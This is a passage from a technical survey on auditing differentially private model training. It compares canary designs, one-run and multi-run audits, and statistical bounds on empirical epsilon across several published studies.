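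The gap between the measured and theoretical ε almost vanished when only the last layer was trained, in a network that had already learned good features from public images. This audit used 1,000 models and the canary that Jagielski and colleagues designed in 2020. For a theoretical ε of 10, the paper's results section reports 9.33 with prepared initial parameters and 9.19 with random ones, but its introduction reports 8.30 and 7.69. A perfect canary would typically give about 8.4 with that many models, so the choice of threshold probably also contributed to the higher pair.

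Developers often start private training from a public model, so pretrained starting weights are realistic, but pretraining them on half of the same dataset helps the auditor more than most public data would. Every run also used the whole dataset as one batch, which removes the privacy protection that random sampling provides. Muthu Selva Annamalai and De Cristofaro left open whether a black-box audit can be tight with sampled batches, ordinary losses and ordinary data.

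### Scoring a different image

Differential privacy limits every test on the final model, so the auditor can measure the loss on any image, not just the canary. Another image gives a stronger test if its loss differs more than the canary's does between models trained with the canary and models trained without it. Yoon, Jeung and No (2024) search for such an image in *Adversarial Sample-Based Approach for Tighter Privacy Auditing in Final Model-Only Scenarios*.

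1. Train one set of models with a blank canary and another set without it.
2. Start from the canary's pixels and keep its label.
3. Adjust the pixels by gradient descent to push the two groups' losses apart, for example by maximising the squared difference of their means divided by the sum of their variances.
4. Measure the loss on the adjusted image in separate models that played no part in the search.

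This search needs the finished model's weights because it follows gradients through the network. On MNIST with a theoretical ε of 10, full batches, random starting weights and 512 models in each group, the empirical ε rose from 4.385 to 4.914. At theoretical values of 1, 2 and 4, it rose by at most 0.13, which is within the variation between repeated audits.

A perfect canary would typically give about 8.4 here, so chance explains less than half of the gap between 4.914 and 10. The canary's loss evidently misses some of the evidence in the weights. But the small improvement suggests that a better way of measuring the canary's effect on the final model will not close the gap unless that effect is also stronger.

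### Choosing the gradients before training

*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) lets the auditor choose a sequence of gradients before training starts, instead of designing an image to produce them. The auditor knows the starting and final weights but none in between. The auditor also knows which steps include the canary, so random sampling plays no part.

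The simplest choice is a Dirac canary on one randomly chosen coordinate. After training, the auditor checks how far that coordinate has moved from its starting value. Cebere and colleagues trained 5,000 models per experiment. The canary always appeared 250 times, but they varied the number of other steps between appearances.

When the canary was included in every training step, the empirical ε matched the theoretical value for two networks trained on CIFAR-10. Using a mislabelled photograph as the canary and scoring it by its loss gave an empirical ε below the theoretical value, and far below it in some settings. In a network with only 68 parameters, the other examples' gradients were not spread thinly enough across the coordinates for a canary gradient in a random coordinate to work. The auditor had to simulate the training first and choose a coordinate that the other examples rarely changed,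 which made the audit nearly tight again.

When the canary appeared only at every fifth or 25th step, the audit fell short. A calculation that assumes the other examples neither undo nor reinforce the canary's effect shows how large the loss can be. The canary still shifts the model by 250 units, but noise now accumulates over 1,250 or 6,250 steps. With a theoretical ε of 10, this lowers μ from 2 to 0.89 or 0.4, and the ε the auditor could find to about 3.8 or 1.6.

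The theoretical ε stays at 10 because the proof does not lower it for noise added after the canary's last appearance. A later gradient could depend on how the canary changed the model, and so preserve evidence of the canary. The proof must cover this case even if it never occurs with ordinary training data.

### Training that remembers

Cebere and colleagues tested this possibility in a model with one parameter. The canary appears only at the first step. At later steps, every other example has the largest gradient that clipping allows, and the gradient's sign depends on whether the parameter is above or below a threshold. The threshold is halfway between the parameter's expected values with and without the canary, so the later updates depend on the evidence of whether the canary was present.

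The process ran for 25 steps with batches of 1 to 16 examples. When the batch was large compared with the noise, the auditor could detect the canary as well at the end as after the first step, so hiding the updates gave no protection. When the batch was small compared with the noise, the examples' gradients could not preserve all the evidence, and the measured ε fell before settling at a constant above zero. In a convex problem, it would have kept falling towards zero.

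Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, constructs a loss function that makes training store a running total of the evidence from each step in a model parameter. The gradient depends on the parameter's current value, so each update can add the latest evidence to the total. The final model then reveals as much as all the intermediate models together. In simulations, the measured ε matched the theoretical one, although Annamalai did not account for random error in the measurement.

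No theorem can therefore guarantee that hiding the updates adds privacy for every possible loss function. Cebere and colleagues add that Annamalai's construction implicitly assumes a large batch relative to the noise, so a theorem about small batches may still be possible. A theorem could also exclude such contrived losses, since nobody trains a network to store an encoded record of its updates. But it is hard to find an assumption that excludes these losses and still holds for real networks.

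### Pretending that the loss is linear

Steinke and colleagues offer an estimate for use until such a theorem exists. They assume that the loss is linear, so that every example's gradient stays the same throughout training. The final model is then a sum of fixed gradients and noise, and the exact privacy loss follows from comparing two distributions:

- without the canary, N(0, σ²T)
- with the canary, Binomial(T, q) + N(0, σ²T)

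The binomial term counts how many of the T batches include the canary. If every batch includes every example, the estimate equals the theoretical ε, because the sum already contains all the useful evidence. With sampled batches, the estimate is lower.

Steinke and colleagues compared it with audits of CIFAR-10 models of similar accuracy, using 512 models with the canary and 512 without it for each batch size.

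| Batch size | Theoretical ε | Linear estimate | Empirical ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 8 | 6.34 | 1.7 |
| 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |

The same pattern appeared when Gemma 2, a language model, was fine-tuned on conversations. As the batch size fell from 2,048 to 512, the theoretical ε rose from 8 to 26, while the estimate stayed near 6 and the empirical ε near 2.

Steinke and colleagues call the estimate predictive of audit results, but it is three to four times too high. It correctly predicts that batch size makes little difference. Developers often use large batches because they lower the theoretical ε, but these results suggest that doing so may bring little real benefit if only the final model is released. However, a weak attack could also give similar results at every batch size while the true leakage rises.

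Gradient canaries came close to the estimate only when the other examples had gradients of zero. On real CIFAR-10 data, they did worse than canaries inserted as examples, although they usually do better. Cebere and colleagues got their tight result under different conditions. Their canary was in every batch, and their tight CIFAR-10 runs lasted only 250 steps at a low learning rate. The runs of Steinke and colleagues were longer, which gave the other examples more time to reverse the canary's effect on the model.

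Steinke and colleagues constructed cases in which the true ε exceeds the linear estimate, so the estimate is not an upper bound. In some cases the excess is small. With three steps, q = 10%, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a penalty that halves the parameter at each step raises ε from 2.222 to 2.274. For most of the settings they tried with this penalty, the estimate was higher than the true value, and it was never more than about 3% too low. The excess can be much larger when a malicious set of training examples makes the model store its history, much as in Annamalai's construction. The final model then leaks the full theoretical ε.

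### Weak canaries or real protection?

The black-box results may be low either because the canaries are too weak to reveal the leakage or because hiding the updates protects the data.

Weak canaries explain part of the gap between empirical and theoretical ε. With the same data, noise and theoretical ε, better starting weights nearly doubled the empirical ε on MNIST and raised it sevenfold on CIFAR-10. Replacing a mislabelled image with a chosen gradient closed the gap when the canary was included in every training step. In both cases, the proof had correctly allowed for leakage that earlier audits failed to detect.

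The evidence for real protection is strongest when many training steps pass without the canary. Cebere and colleagues let the auditor choose the gradient directly, so the canary could hardly have been stronger, yet noise from later steps still masked much of its effect. The effect was preserved only with an artificial loss. In ordinary training, random sampling also leaves the canary out of most steps. With a sampling rate of q = 1%, it is absent from about 99 steps in 100. When an audit measures an ε of 1.6 against a theoretical 8, the gap probably reflects both real protection and a weak canary, but no experiment has yet measured how much each contributes.

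A 2026 defence makes low audit results even harder to interpret. In each run, Modi and colleagues give every training example an outlier score, using only that example and the privately trained model, and filter out the most suspicious ones. They prove that this leaves the theoretical ε unchanged. On standard benchmarks, existing audits with planted examples then gave an empirical ε close to zero, and the models lost almost no accuracy.

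Such a filter easily detects mislabelled and blank images, because the features that make them good canaries also make them look like outliers. Modi and colleagues therefore designed canaries to defeat their own defence, but the filtered training still gave lower audit results than ordinary DP-SGD. They conclude that either the filtered algorithm leaks less than its theoretical ε allows, or auditors need stronger tests.

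## Can many canaries be tested in a single training run?

Testing one canary over thousands of training runs is practical for a small image classifier but not for a large language model. In a one-run audit, the auditor plants many canaries in a single model and treats each as a separate trial. Auditors had already pooled canaries this way, but they had no proof that the result was valid until Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) gave one in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*.

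### The one-run procedure

1. Choose m canaries and flip a fair coin for each one to decide whether to include it.
2. Train one model on the included canaries, together with any ordinary examples.
3. Compute a score for all m canaries, included or not.
4. Guess "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and abstain on the rest.
5. Count the right guesses.

An auditor who sees only the final model scores each canary by its negative loss. With access to every update, the auditor can instead take the dot product of each update with the canary's gradient and add up the results.

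*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) calls random inclusion the key statistical assumption behind both multi-run and one-run audits. Without it, the included canaries might differ from the excluded ones in some other way, and an attacker could tell them apart even if the model leaked nothing. If a developer can't add canaries but has randomly split the data into training and held-out sets, *The search for better empirical privacy metrics*, by Haney, Pujol and Desfontaines, suggests sampling test cases from both sets afterwards. These test cases are ordinary examples, which are usually hard to detect.

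### The limit on right guesses

Suppose δ = 0, and fix every coin except the one for a single canary. Before training, the odds that this canary is in the data are 1 to 1. Any training result is at most e^ε times as likely with the canary as without it, so by Bayes' rule the odds after seeing the result are at most e^ε to 1. A guess of "in" is therefore right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The same bound holds for a guess of "out".

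This limit holds whatever the other coins show. Even if the auditor learned whether all the earlier guesses were right, the next guess would face the same limit. Adding the guesses one at a time then gives, for r guesses and any number v,

Pr[at least v right guesses] ≤ Pr[Binomial(r, e^ε/(1 + e^ε)) ≥ v].

The guesses may depend on one another because they all come from the same model, but this dependence cannot raise the probability of getting at least a given number right above what this binomial distribution gives. Randomised response that reports each coin truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) meets this limit exactly, so a tighter bound needs further assumptions about the algorithm.

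Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 80 right. The raw estimate of ε is ln(80/20) ≈ 1.39. For a 95% lower bound, the auditor finds the success rate that would produce 80 or more right guesses with probability 5%. That rate is 72.3%, so the empirical ε is ln(0.723/0.277) ≈ 0.96. If the auditor made 1,000 guesses and got them all right, the bound would be 5.8, slightly more than the direct formula can give for a multi-run audit with 2,000 models.

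When δ is above zero, a few rare results may reveal some of the coins outright. Steinke and colleagues prove that this adds at most 2mδ to the right-hand side of the inequality, and usually much less. With 100 canaries and δ = 10⁻⁵, this is at most 0.2 percentage points. With 5,000 canaries, the 2mδ limit rises to 10 points, and adding that much would make a 95% bound impossible. But if the auditor guesses on only 100 of the 5,000, their exact formula adds about 0.7 points, and the bound falls from 0.96 to 0.94. The correction depends on all m canaries, including those on which the auditor abstains.

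### Why abstaining helps

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 canaries whose scores follow normal distributions with means one standard deviation apart. This corresponds to μ = 1, or an ε of about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The table shows typical results when the auditor guesses on all the canaries or only on those with the most extreme scores.

| Guesses | Right guesses | Raw estimate of ε | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
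| 1,000 | 692 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 90 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 19 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

Abstaining on unclear cases raises the auditor's accuracy, but with too few guesses, high accuracy could be luck. The auditor must choose the number of guesses in advance. Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers and reported the best result, which they acknowledge should reduce the stated confidence. An extension of their theorem accounts for this selection.

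### What the first one-run audits found

For their white-box audit, Steinke and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 Dirac canaries, each on its own coordinate. The lower bounds on ε were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 for theoretical values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy only slightly, from 78% to 76% at ε = 8. More canaries gave better bounds, although the improvement levelled off. Adding ordinary training examples made no difference, as expected if their gradients barely affect the canaries' coordinates.

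The black-box audit used test-set photographs as canaries, either with random wrong labels or with their original labels. Steinke and colleagues reported whichever kind gave the higher bound. This audit needed a moderate number of canaries, because too few gave too little evidence and too many, they suggest, exceeded the model's capacity to memorise them. Adding ordinary examples weakened the audit considerably, and the researchers could not tell whether the final model leaked less or the attack was just weak.

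A single run with many canaries may still give an empirical ε far below the theoretical one. In a later black-box audit, Dagréou and colleagues planted 1,000 mislabelled images in the CIFAR-10 training data of a Wide ResNet with a theoretical ε of 10. The empirical ε averaged 0.45 over 15 audits, with a standard deviation of 0.43.

### Leaving one random canary out

In *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML*, Pillutla, Andrew and colleagues (2023) independently developed a compromise that still trains many models but tests many canaries in each.

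Pillutla and colleagues draw the K canaries at random from one distribution. This avoids the problem with comparing models that have K fixed canaries to models that have none, which would not work well because the guarantee for K examples allows a privacy loss of up to Kε.

1. Draw K canaries and train one model with all of them and another with only K − 1.
2. Test the first model for each of its K canaries.
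3. Test the second model for fresh canaries from the same distribution, which neither model has seen.
4. Repeat with new canaries and new models.

The left-out canary is another random draw, so the fresh canaries can substitute for it. The share of included canaries that the auditor flags estimates the TPR, and the share of fresh canaries it flags estimates the FPR. These rates describe two datasets that differ in one example, so the ordinary limit with a single ε applies.

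K independent tests on a model would shrink the margin of error by a factor of √K. The tests are correlated, so Pillutla and colleagues derived confidence intervals that adjust to the correlation in the data. In an experiment on a simple Gaussian mechanism, their method needed up to 16 times fewer samples than a standard audit. But the random canaries act as extra noise for one another, which lowers the privacy loss the audit can detect.

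### Trade-off curves and paired canaries

The first one-run bounds are weak partly because the binomial limit allows for an algorithm like randomised response, which leaks the full ε about every canary. Like the direct formula in multi-run audits, this limit gives low bounds for Gaussian noise.

*Auditing f-differential privacy in one run* (Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri, 2025) addresses this by testing a trade-off curve instead of a single ε. The auditor proposes a curve, such as the one for μ = 0.5, and calculates the maximum number of correct guesses it allows. If the actual number is higher, the auditor rejects the curve and tries a less private one. The first curve that isn't rejected gives the lower bound on ε.

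Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, derive a similar method by treating each coin flip as one bit sent over a noisy channel, where training is the channel and the auditor's guess is the received bit. The trade-off curve limits how much information gets through, and therefore how low the error rate can be. In the example with 692 right guesses out of 1,000, this gives an ε of about 3.7 with the Gaussian curve, compared with 0.7 from the binomial limit. The calculation assumes that errors on different canaries are independent.

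In tests on a plain Gaussian mechanism, Xiang and colleagues' method gave almost tight bounds, unlike the original one-run method. The original method was nearly tight for randomised response at low ε, but needed about ten times as many canaries as their method. On DP-SGD with Dirac canaries, their method gave higher bounds than the original, but these were still not tight with 10,000 canaries.

The auditor can also arrange the canaries in pairs, include one from each pair at random, and guess which one it was by comparing their scores, which requires no threshold. If each canary's scores have μ = 1 and the two canaries don't affect each other, the share of right guesses rises from 69% to 76%, although 1,000 canaries provide only 500 guesses. This gives a lower bound on the privacy loss from replacing one example with another. Replacement can shift DP-SGD's gradient sum by up to 2C, rather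 than C, so its theoretical ε is higher, and the auditor must compare the result with that ε rather than the ε for adding one example.

### Leaks that one run can miss

In *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett analyse the paired version. They give three examples of algorithms with no privacy (infinite ε) that can pass a one-run audit even when the auditor makes the best possible guesses.

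- One algorithm picks a random record and publishes it. The auditor learns everything about one canary and nothing about the others, so over many guesses the accuracy is close to 50%.
- Another publishes the entire dataset with a small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. If that probability is 1%, the expected accuracy is 50.5%, because a single run will probably miss the leak.
- The last takes a list of bits and reveals only whether the number of ones is odd or even. Someone who knows every other bit can work out the remaining one, but an auditor who knows none of them learns nothing about any single bit.

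A multi-run audit would eventually expose all three. Differential privacy protects even the most exposed record, in the worst outcome, against an attacker who knows all the other records, but a one-run audit must rely on several exposed canaries, whatever outcome occurs, and an auditor who does not know the coin flips for the other canaries. Keinan and colleagues prove that as the number of canaries grows without limit, the audit is tight only if the number that leak nearly the full ε under these conditions also grows without limit.

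Abstaining helps with the first problem if enough canaries are badly exposed. For the third, they propose telling the auditor how the coin landed after each guess. This is valid because the limit on each guess's accuracy holds even if the auditor knows how the other coins landed.

### How canaries interfere

Interference occurs when including or excluding one canary changes the score of another. The odd-or-even algorithm is an extreme case, but interference also happens in ordinary training, as Dagréou and colleagues show for two canaries in least squares.

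Let r₁ and r₂ be the canaries' residuals in a model trained without either, and a₁ the leverage of the first canary. Their overlap is b = x₁ᵀK⁻¹x₂, which has the same form as leverage but involves both inputs. Training on the first canary moves the parameters by −r₁K⁻¹x₁/(1 + a₁), so the second canary's residual becomes

r₂ − r₁b/(1 + a₁).

If b = 0, the second canary's loss doesn't change. Otherwise, it changes by

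−r₁r₂b/(1 + a₁) + ½ · (r₁b/(1 + a₁))².

For example, suppose both canaries have a residual of 2 and a leverage of 1, and K is the identity matrix, so b is the cosine of the angle between the inputs. Without interference, training on the second canary lowers its loss by 1.5. The table shows what happens as the inputs become more alike.

| Cosine between the inputs | Fall in the second canary's loss from including only the first | Further fall from also including the second |
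|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

When two canaries are similar, training on the first also lowers the loss on the second. The auditor may then conclude that the second was included when it wasn't. If the second was included, it has less effect on its own loss because the first has already lowered it. If the two have identical inputs and labels, the auditor can tell from the loss only how many were included, not which.

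Making the labels more wrong does not solve this problem. For small effects, a canary with residual r₁ changes its own loss by about r₁²a and the loss of another canary with residual r₂ by about r₁r₂b. If the residuals are equal, the ratio of interference to signal is b/a, so larger residuals increase both by the same factor.

Dagréou and colleagues extend the argument to deep networks through the last layer, which is linear in the activations it receives. Two photographs with different pixels can therefore interfere if the network represents them similarly. This is a particular risk for mislabelled canaries drawn at random from CIFAR-10, because 1,000 of them would include about 100 images of each class. When the researchers designed canaries with less similar representations, the interference they measured fell about tenfold.

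Even with these canaries, one run was less informative than many. In a network trained without differential privacy, 1,000 of them in a single run gave a TPR of 31% at a 5% FPR, while a single optimised canary tested over 1,288 runs reached 72%. The comparison is loose because the first rate is averaged over canaries and the second over training runs. The one-run audit took about 1.3 GPU-hours, including canary design, compared with about 170 for the multi-run audit.

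### Is some interference worth accepting?

Xiang and colleagues prove that no attack can reach the minimum error rate the trade-off curve allows if its guess about a canary depends at all on the other canaries' coins. They conclude that one run needs at least as many independent sources of noise as canaries. Dirac canaries in a large network meet this condition easily, because every coordinate has its own noise. A mechanism that releases ten noisy sums could not support an audit with 1,000 canaries.

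They recommend avoiding interference in every audit, but their argument concerns the average error over all canaries. An auditor who can skip uncertain guesses may do better by accepting some interference. Keinan and colleagues audited a simulated DP-SGD with 1,000 coordinates and a theoretical ε of 2, always making 100 guesses. With one canary per coordinate, the average lower bound on ε was 0.49. With eight per coordinate, it rose to 0.62 because the auditor could choose the clearest 100 cases from 8,000 canaries instead of 1,000. Adding more canaries eventually made the bound worse.

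In a simpler version with a single training step, revealing the coins after each guess removed this disadvantage. The bounds kept rising with more canaries per coordinate, whereas those from the standard audit fell when there were more than five per coordinate. Keinan and colleagues have not yet tested this in realistic training.

### Using the scores themselves

Turning a score into a guess discards how far the score is from the threshold. Agrawal and colleagues use the scores themselves. They add up each canary's dot products from all the training steps, then estimate the mean and standard deviation of these totals separately for the included and excluded canaries. They construct a 95% confidence region for these four numbers, calculate ε for every pair of normal distributions in the region, and report the lowest ε.

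They compared the three methods on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 Dirac canaries and a theoretical ε of 8.

| One-run method | Empirical ε |
|---|---|
| Binomial limit (Steinke and colleagues) | 3.33 |
| Trade-off curve (Mahloujifar and colleagues) | 4.70 |
| Normal distributions fitted to the scores (Agrawal and colleagues) | 6.65 |

The new method recovered between 63% and 84% of ε across the theoretical values they tried. It gave higher bounds with 100 canaries than the other two methods did with nearly 2,500. These higher bounds help auditors find errors. In one test, they doubled the number of training steps without adjusting the noise, which raised the true ε from 8 to 12.12. The new method's bound of 9.78 exceeded the promised 8 and revealed the error, while the other two methods gave bounds of only 4.32 and 6.65.

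Keeping the real values probably explains only part of this gain. At this level of privacy, thresholded guesses need about twice as many canaries to estimate μ with the same precision, which matters little with 5,000 canaries. If the scores are independent and normal, counting correct guesses and applying the Gaussian curve would typically give an ε of about 7. The older methods give a lower ε mainly because they don't assume a particular distribution for the scores, but also because they have to correct for searching over thresholds.

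The assumption is well founded for Dirac canaries. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the totals approach normal distributions if the other examples contribute nothing in the canary's direction and the canary's clipped gradient has length C at every step. Dirac canaries effectively meet both conditions.

A mislabelled photograph may meet neither condition. The proof also doesn't cover black-box audits, where the auditor has only one final loss per canary instead of a sum over thousands of noisy updates.

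## Are mislabelled examples the best canaries?

Mislabelled canaries are easy to make, so auditors often try them first. When a model trains without differential privacy, they are far easier to detect than ordinary examples. Under DP-SGD, an auditor who sees only the final model gains little from changing the labels. Optimised canaries usually give higher bounds, but these are still a small fraction of the theoretical ε.

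### Wrong labels compared with right ones

Dagréou and colleagues compared mislabelled and correctly labelled canaries in one-run audits of a Wide ResNet trained without differential privacy. They used augmentation and weight averaging, without which every mislabelled canary is detectable. At an FPR of 5%, the TPR on CIFAR-10 averaged 22% for mislabelled canaries and 5% for correctly labelled ones, no better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, the rates were 33% and 6%. Most auditors run only one audit, so the worst of the 15 results matters too. For mislabelled canaries, it was 12% on CIFAR-10 and 24% on CIFAR-100, both well above guessing.

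DP-SGD removes most of this advantage. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2026) audited a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with a theoretical ε of 8, using 1,000 canaries and averaging over five runs. When they guessed separately whether each canary was in the training data, the empirical ε was 0.308 for mislabelled canaries and 0.285 for correctly labelled ones. When they guessed which canary of each pair was in the training data, it was 0.225 for mislabelled canaries and 0.405 for correctly labelled ones.

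They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and with models pretrained on public images. Mislabelled examples had the higher average in nine of the 16 comparisons at ε = 8, close to the eight expected by chance.

Dagréou and colleagues found a somewhat clearer difference at a theoretical ε of 10. The empirical ε averaged 0.45 (standard deviation 0.43) for mislabelled photographs and 0.21 (standard deviation 0.20) for correctly labelled ones. With 15 audits of each kind, the difference is about two standard errors, so wrong labels probably help a little at this privacy level. At a theoretical ε of 4, mislabelled photographs gave a lower empirical ε than correctly labelled ones, 0.16 compared with 0.25.

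A likely reason is that clipping and noise remove both benefits of a wrong label. Many ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs already have gradients that reach the clipping norm, so a wrong label can't lengthen their clipped gradients. The noise also keeps the model from learning the wrong label, so the large loss gap that makes these canaries easy to detect in ordinary training never develops.

### ClipBKD: an unusual input with a wrong label

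An auditor who tests one canary at a time can choose a much stronger one. Modi and colleagues compared three kinds of canary at a theoretical ε of 10, training 200 models with each canary and 200 without it. The adversarial image in the table is a photograph altered in small steps until the model predicts a chosen class.

| Canary | Empirical ε, CIFAR-10 | Empirical ε, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled image | 0.47 | 2.45 |
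| Adversarial image | 1.14 | 3.03 |
| ClipBKD | 2.93 | 3.46 |

A perfect canary would typically give a bound above 7 with this many models. The bounds may be too high, because Modi and colleagues chose the best threshold using the same scores from which they computed the bounds, but they did this for all three canaries. The mislabelled image worked much better on MNIST, where the network's test accuracy was 99%, than on CIFAR-10, where it was 71%. This fits the earlier observation that a wrong label stands out more in an accurate model.

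Jagielski and colleagues designed ClipBKD, short for clipping-aware backdoor, after finding that clipping defeated existing attacks. A standard backdoor attack adds a white square to the corner of some training images and changes their labels. On Fashion-MNIST, this attack gave an empirical ε of at most 0.11, even when training used clipping without noise. In logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, an example's gradient is its error multiplied by its input. The backdoor relied on a large error, but clipping removes the extra gradient length that a large error produces.

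They therefore looked for an input whose gradient would be easy to distinguish from those of the other examples. The ideal input would minimise the variance of the dot product between its gradient and the other examples' gradients. That variance changes as the model trains, so they instead minimised the variance of the dot product between the input and the other inputs, which gives an upper bound for every logistic regression model.

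1. Compute the singular value decomposition of the training inputs, which gives a set of perpendicular directions and measures how far the data extend along each.
2. Take the direction with the smallest singular value, and scale it to the length of a typical input.
3. Label this input with the class to which a trained model gives the lowest probability.
4. Insert one or more copies into the training data.

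The least-squares example shows why this works. Among inputs of a given length, the leverage xᵀK⁻¹x is greatest in this direction. ClipBKD therefore combines the large residual of a wrong label with the highest leverage possible at that length.

Jagielski and colleagues analysed a similar canary in ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on large parameters. Changing the canary's label from −½ to +½ moves the solution by 1/(1 + λ + s), where s is the sum of the squared components of the other inputs in the canary's direction. With a negligible λ, the shift is 1 if no other input has a component in that direction and about 0.01 if s = 100.

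The starting weights also had a large effect. In a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST with clipping but no noise, ClipBKD gave a bound of 4.54, the highest the audit could measure, when every run started from the same weights. With the usual random starting weights, the bound fell to 0.79 for a clipping norm of C = 2 and 0.10 for C = 0.5. A smaller C limits how much the canary can change the model, so the same variation in starting weights hides more of the canary's effect. The privacy guarantee holds for any fixed starting weights, so an auditor can legitimately use the same ones in every run.

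ClipBKD does not always outperform adversarial images. *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2022) found that the two performed about equally well on DP-SGD.

ClipBKD also suits one-run audits poorly, because the auditor needs many canaries and only one direction can have the lowest variance. Boglioni and colleagues tried 1,000 singular directions on CIFAR-10 and got an empirical ε of 0.270 with paired guesses at ε = 8, less than for ordinary photographs. But they describe using the top directions, whereas Jagielski and colleagues used the one with the smallest singular value. If Boglioni and colleagues' code matches their description, they tested nearly the opposite of ClipBKD. MNIST images have only 784 pixels, so there cannot be 1,000 perpendicular directions for that dataset.

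### Metagradient canaries: differentiating through training

Boglioni and colleagues instead optimise the canaries for what a black-box audit measures. A good canary has a low loss if the model trained on it and a high loss if it didn't. They therefore minimise

Σ L(w, z) over the included canaries − Σ L(w, z) over the excluded canaries,

where L(w, z) is the loss of the trained model w on canary z. They reduce this quantity with metagradients. A metagradient is the derivative of a result of training with respect to something fixed before training, in this case the canaries' pixels. It shows how a small change to each pixel would alter the final losses, including the effect of that change on every training step.

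1. Start with 1,000 ordinary training images.
2. Split them at random into an included half and an excluded half.
3. Train a small network, ResNet-9, without differential privacy on the dataset and the included half, with new starting weights and a new order of examples.
4. Compute the metagradient and adjust the pixels of all 1,000 canaries.
5. Repeat from the second step, 500 times in total.

The finished canaries look like random shapes and patterns. The labels don't change during the process, but a label on a meaningless pattern is about as hard to predict from the rest of the data as a wrong label on a photograph.

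In the CIFAR-10 audit at a theoretical ε of 8, paired guesses gave an empirical ε of 0.732 for metagradient canaries, 0.405 for correctly labelled photographs and 0.225 for mislabelled ones. At a theoretical ε of 1, the empirical ε for metagradient canaries was zero. Boglioni and colleagues attribute the less consistent results at low ε to noise that hides the signs of memorisation.

Both parts of the objective matter, because a canary whose label is easy to learn may also be easy to predict without training on it. Modi and colleagues started from an MNIST digit 1 labelled 0 and tried to design a canary that would get past their outlier filter. Their objective lowered the untrained model's loss on the wrong label and penalised gradients large enough to trigger the filter. Without the filter, the optimised canary gave an empirical ε of 1.96, compared with 2.45 for the original. The drop may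 be partly due to chance, but training can change the loss less when a canary already fits its label.

### Gradient Max: optimising only for length

A reviewer of the metagradient paper suggested testing whether a large gradient is enough to make a good canary. If it were, an auditor could skip the metagradients and search for images with the longest gradients. For this test, which they call Gradient Max, Boglioni and colleagues trained one ResNet-9 without differential privacy, then adjusted the pixels of 1,000 test images to maximise the length of each image's gradient in that network.

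The table gives the empirical ε from paired guesses when the theoretical ε is 8. In each cell, the first number is for training from scratch and the second is for privately fine-tuning a pretrained model.

| Canary | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 0.41 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.35 | 0.02 / 0.32 | 0.02 / 0.06 |
| Wrong label | 0.23 / 0.63 | 0.09 / 0.19 | 0.07 / 0.10 | 0.14 / 0.40 |
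| Metagradient | 0.73 / 1.21 | 0.74 / 1.29 | 0.67 / 1.47 | 0.68 / 1.48 |
| Gradient Max | 0.97 / 1.79 | 0.76 / 1.30 | 0.49 / 0.92 | 0.45 / 0.23 |

Gradient Max did better than the metagradient canaries on CIFAR-10, about as well on CIFAR-100, and worse on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. When the auditors guessed about each canary separately, Gradient Max again did better on CIFAR-10 and worse on Fashion-MNIST.

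The CIFAR-10 result supports the large-gradient idea, but clipping makes the result hard to explain by gradient length alone. The gradient is Jᵀ(p − y), so optimisation can lengthen it by making the network confidently wrong about the image, as a wrong label also does, or by changing the image so that J becomes larger, for example through larger activations. If a mislabelled photograph's gradient exceeds the clipping threshold C, DP-SGD clips it to the same length as the optimised image's gradient, so any remaining advantage must come from direction. Images altered this heavily probably produce unusual activations, and therefore gradients that overlap less with those of real photographs. Boglioni and colleagues did not report the lengths or directions of these gradients during private training, so this explanation is untested.

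Gradient length is an unreliable criterion for choosing canaries, though it can produce good ones. On Fashion-MNIST with a pretrained model, images optimised for gradient length did worse than mislabelled photographs, and far worse than the metagradient canaries. In federated learning, Maddock and colleagues had similarly found that aiming for very long gradients weakened their crafted canaries. Under the metagradient objective, a longer gradient is an improvement only if the gap in the final losses grows.

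### IBIS: designing the canaries as a set

In a one-run audit, a canary that works well alone may interfere with the others. The metagradient objective tests the canaries together but has no explicit penalty for interference. Dagréou and colleagues add one in a method called IBIS, which first selects real training images and then modifies them.

1. Estimate the self-influence of every training image, and keep the 10,000 images with the highest values.
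2. Choose the image with the highest self-influence. Then repeatedly add the image with the greatest ratio of self-influence to the strongest influence on its score from any image already chosen, until there are 1,000.
3. Train one model without these images and another with all of them.
4. Adjust the canaries' pixels by gradient descent, leaving their labels unchanged, and update the second model a little after each adjustment.

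The selection probably includes some natural labelling errors, which tend to have high self-influence. The last step minimises

Σ [L(θ_all, z) − L(θ_none, z)] + λ · Σ ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩².

Here θ_all and θ_none are the models trained with all the canaries and with none, and φ(x) is the network's internal representation of image x. The first sum rewards canaries whose loss falls when the model trains on them. The second sum, over all pairs of canaries, penalises similar representations, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

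Comparing "all" with "none" saves a lot of computation because IBIS keeps updating the same model, while the metagradient method trains a new one for every random split. Without the penalty, though, a group of similar canaries with the same label would together teach the model that label. Each would then appear to have a large effect, even though an auditor couldn't tell which of them the model had trained on.

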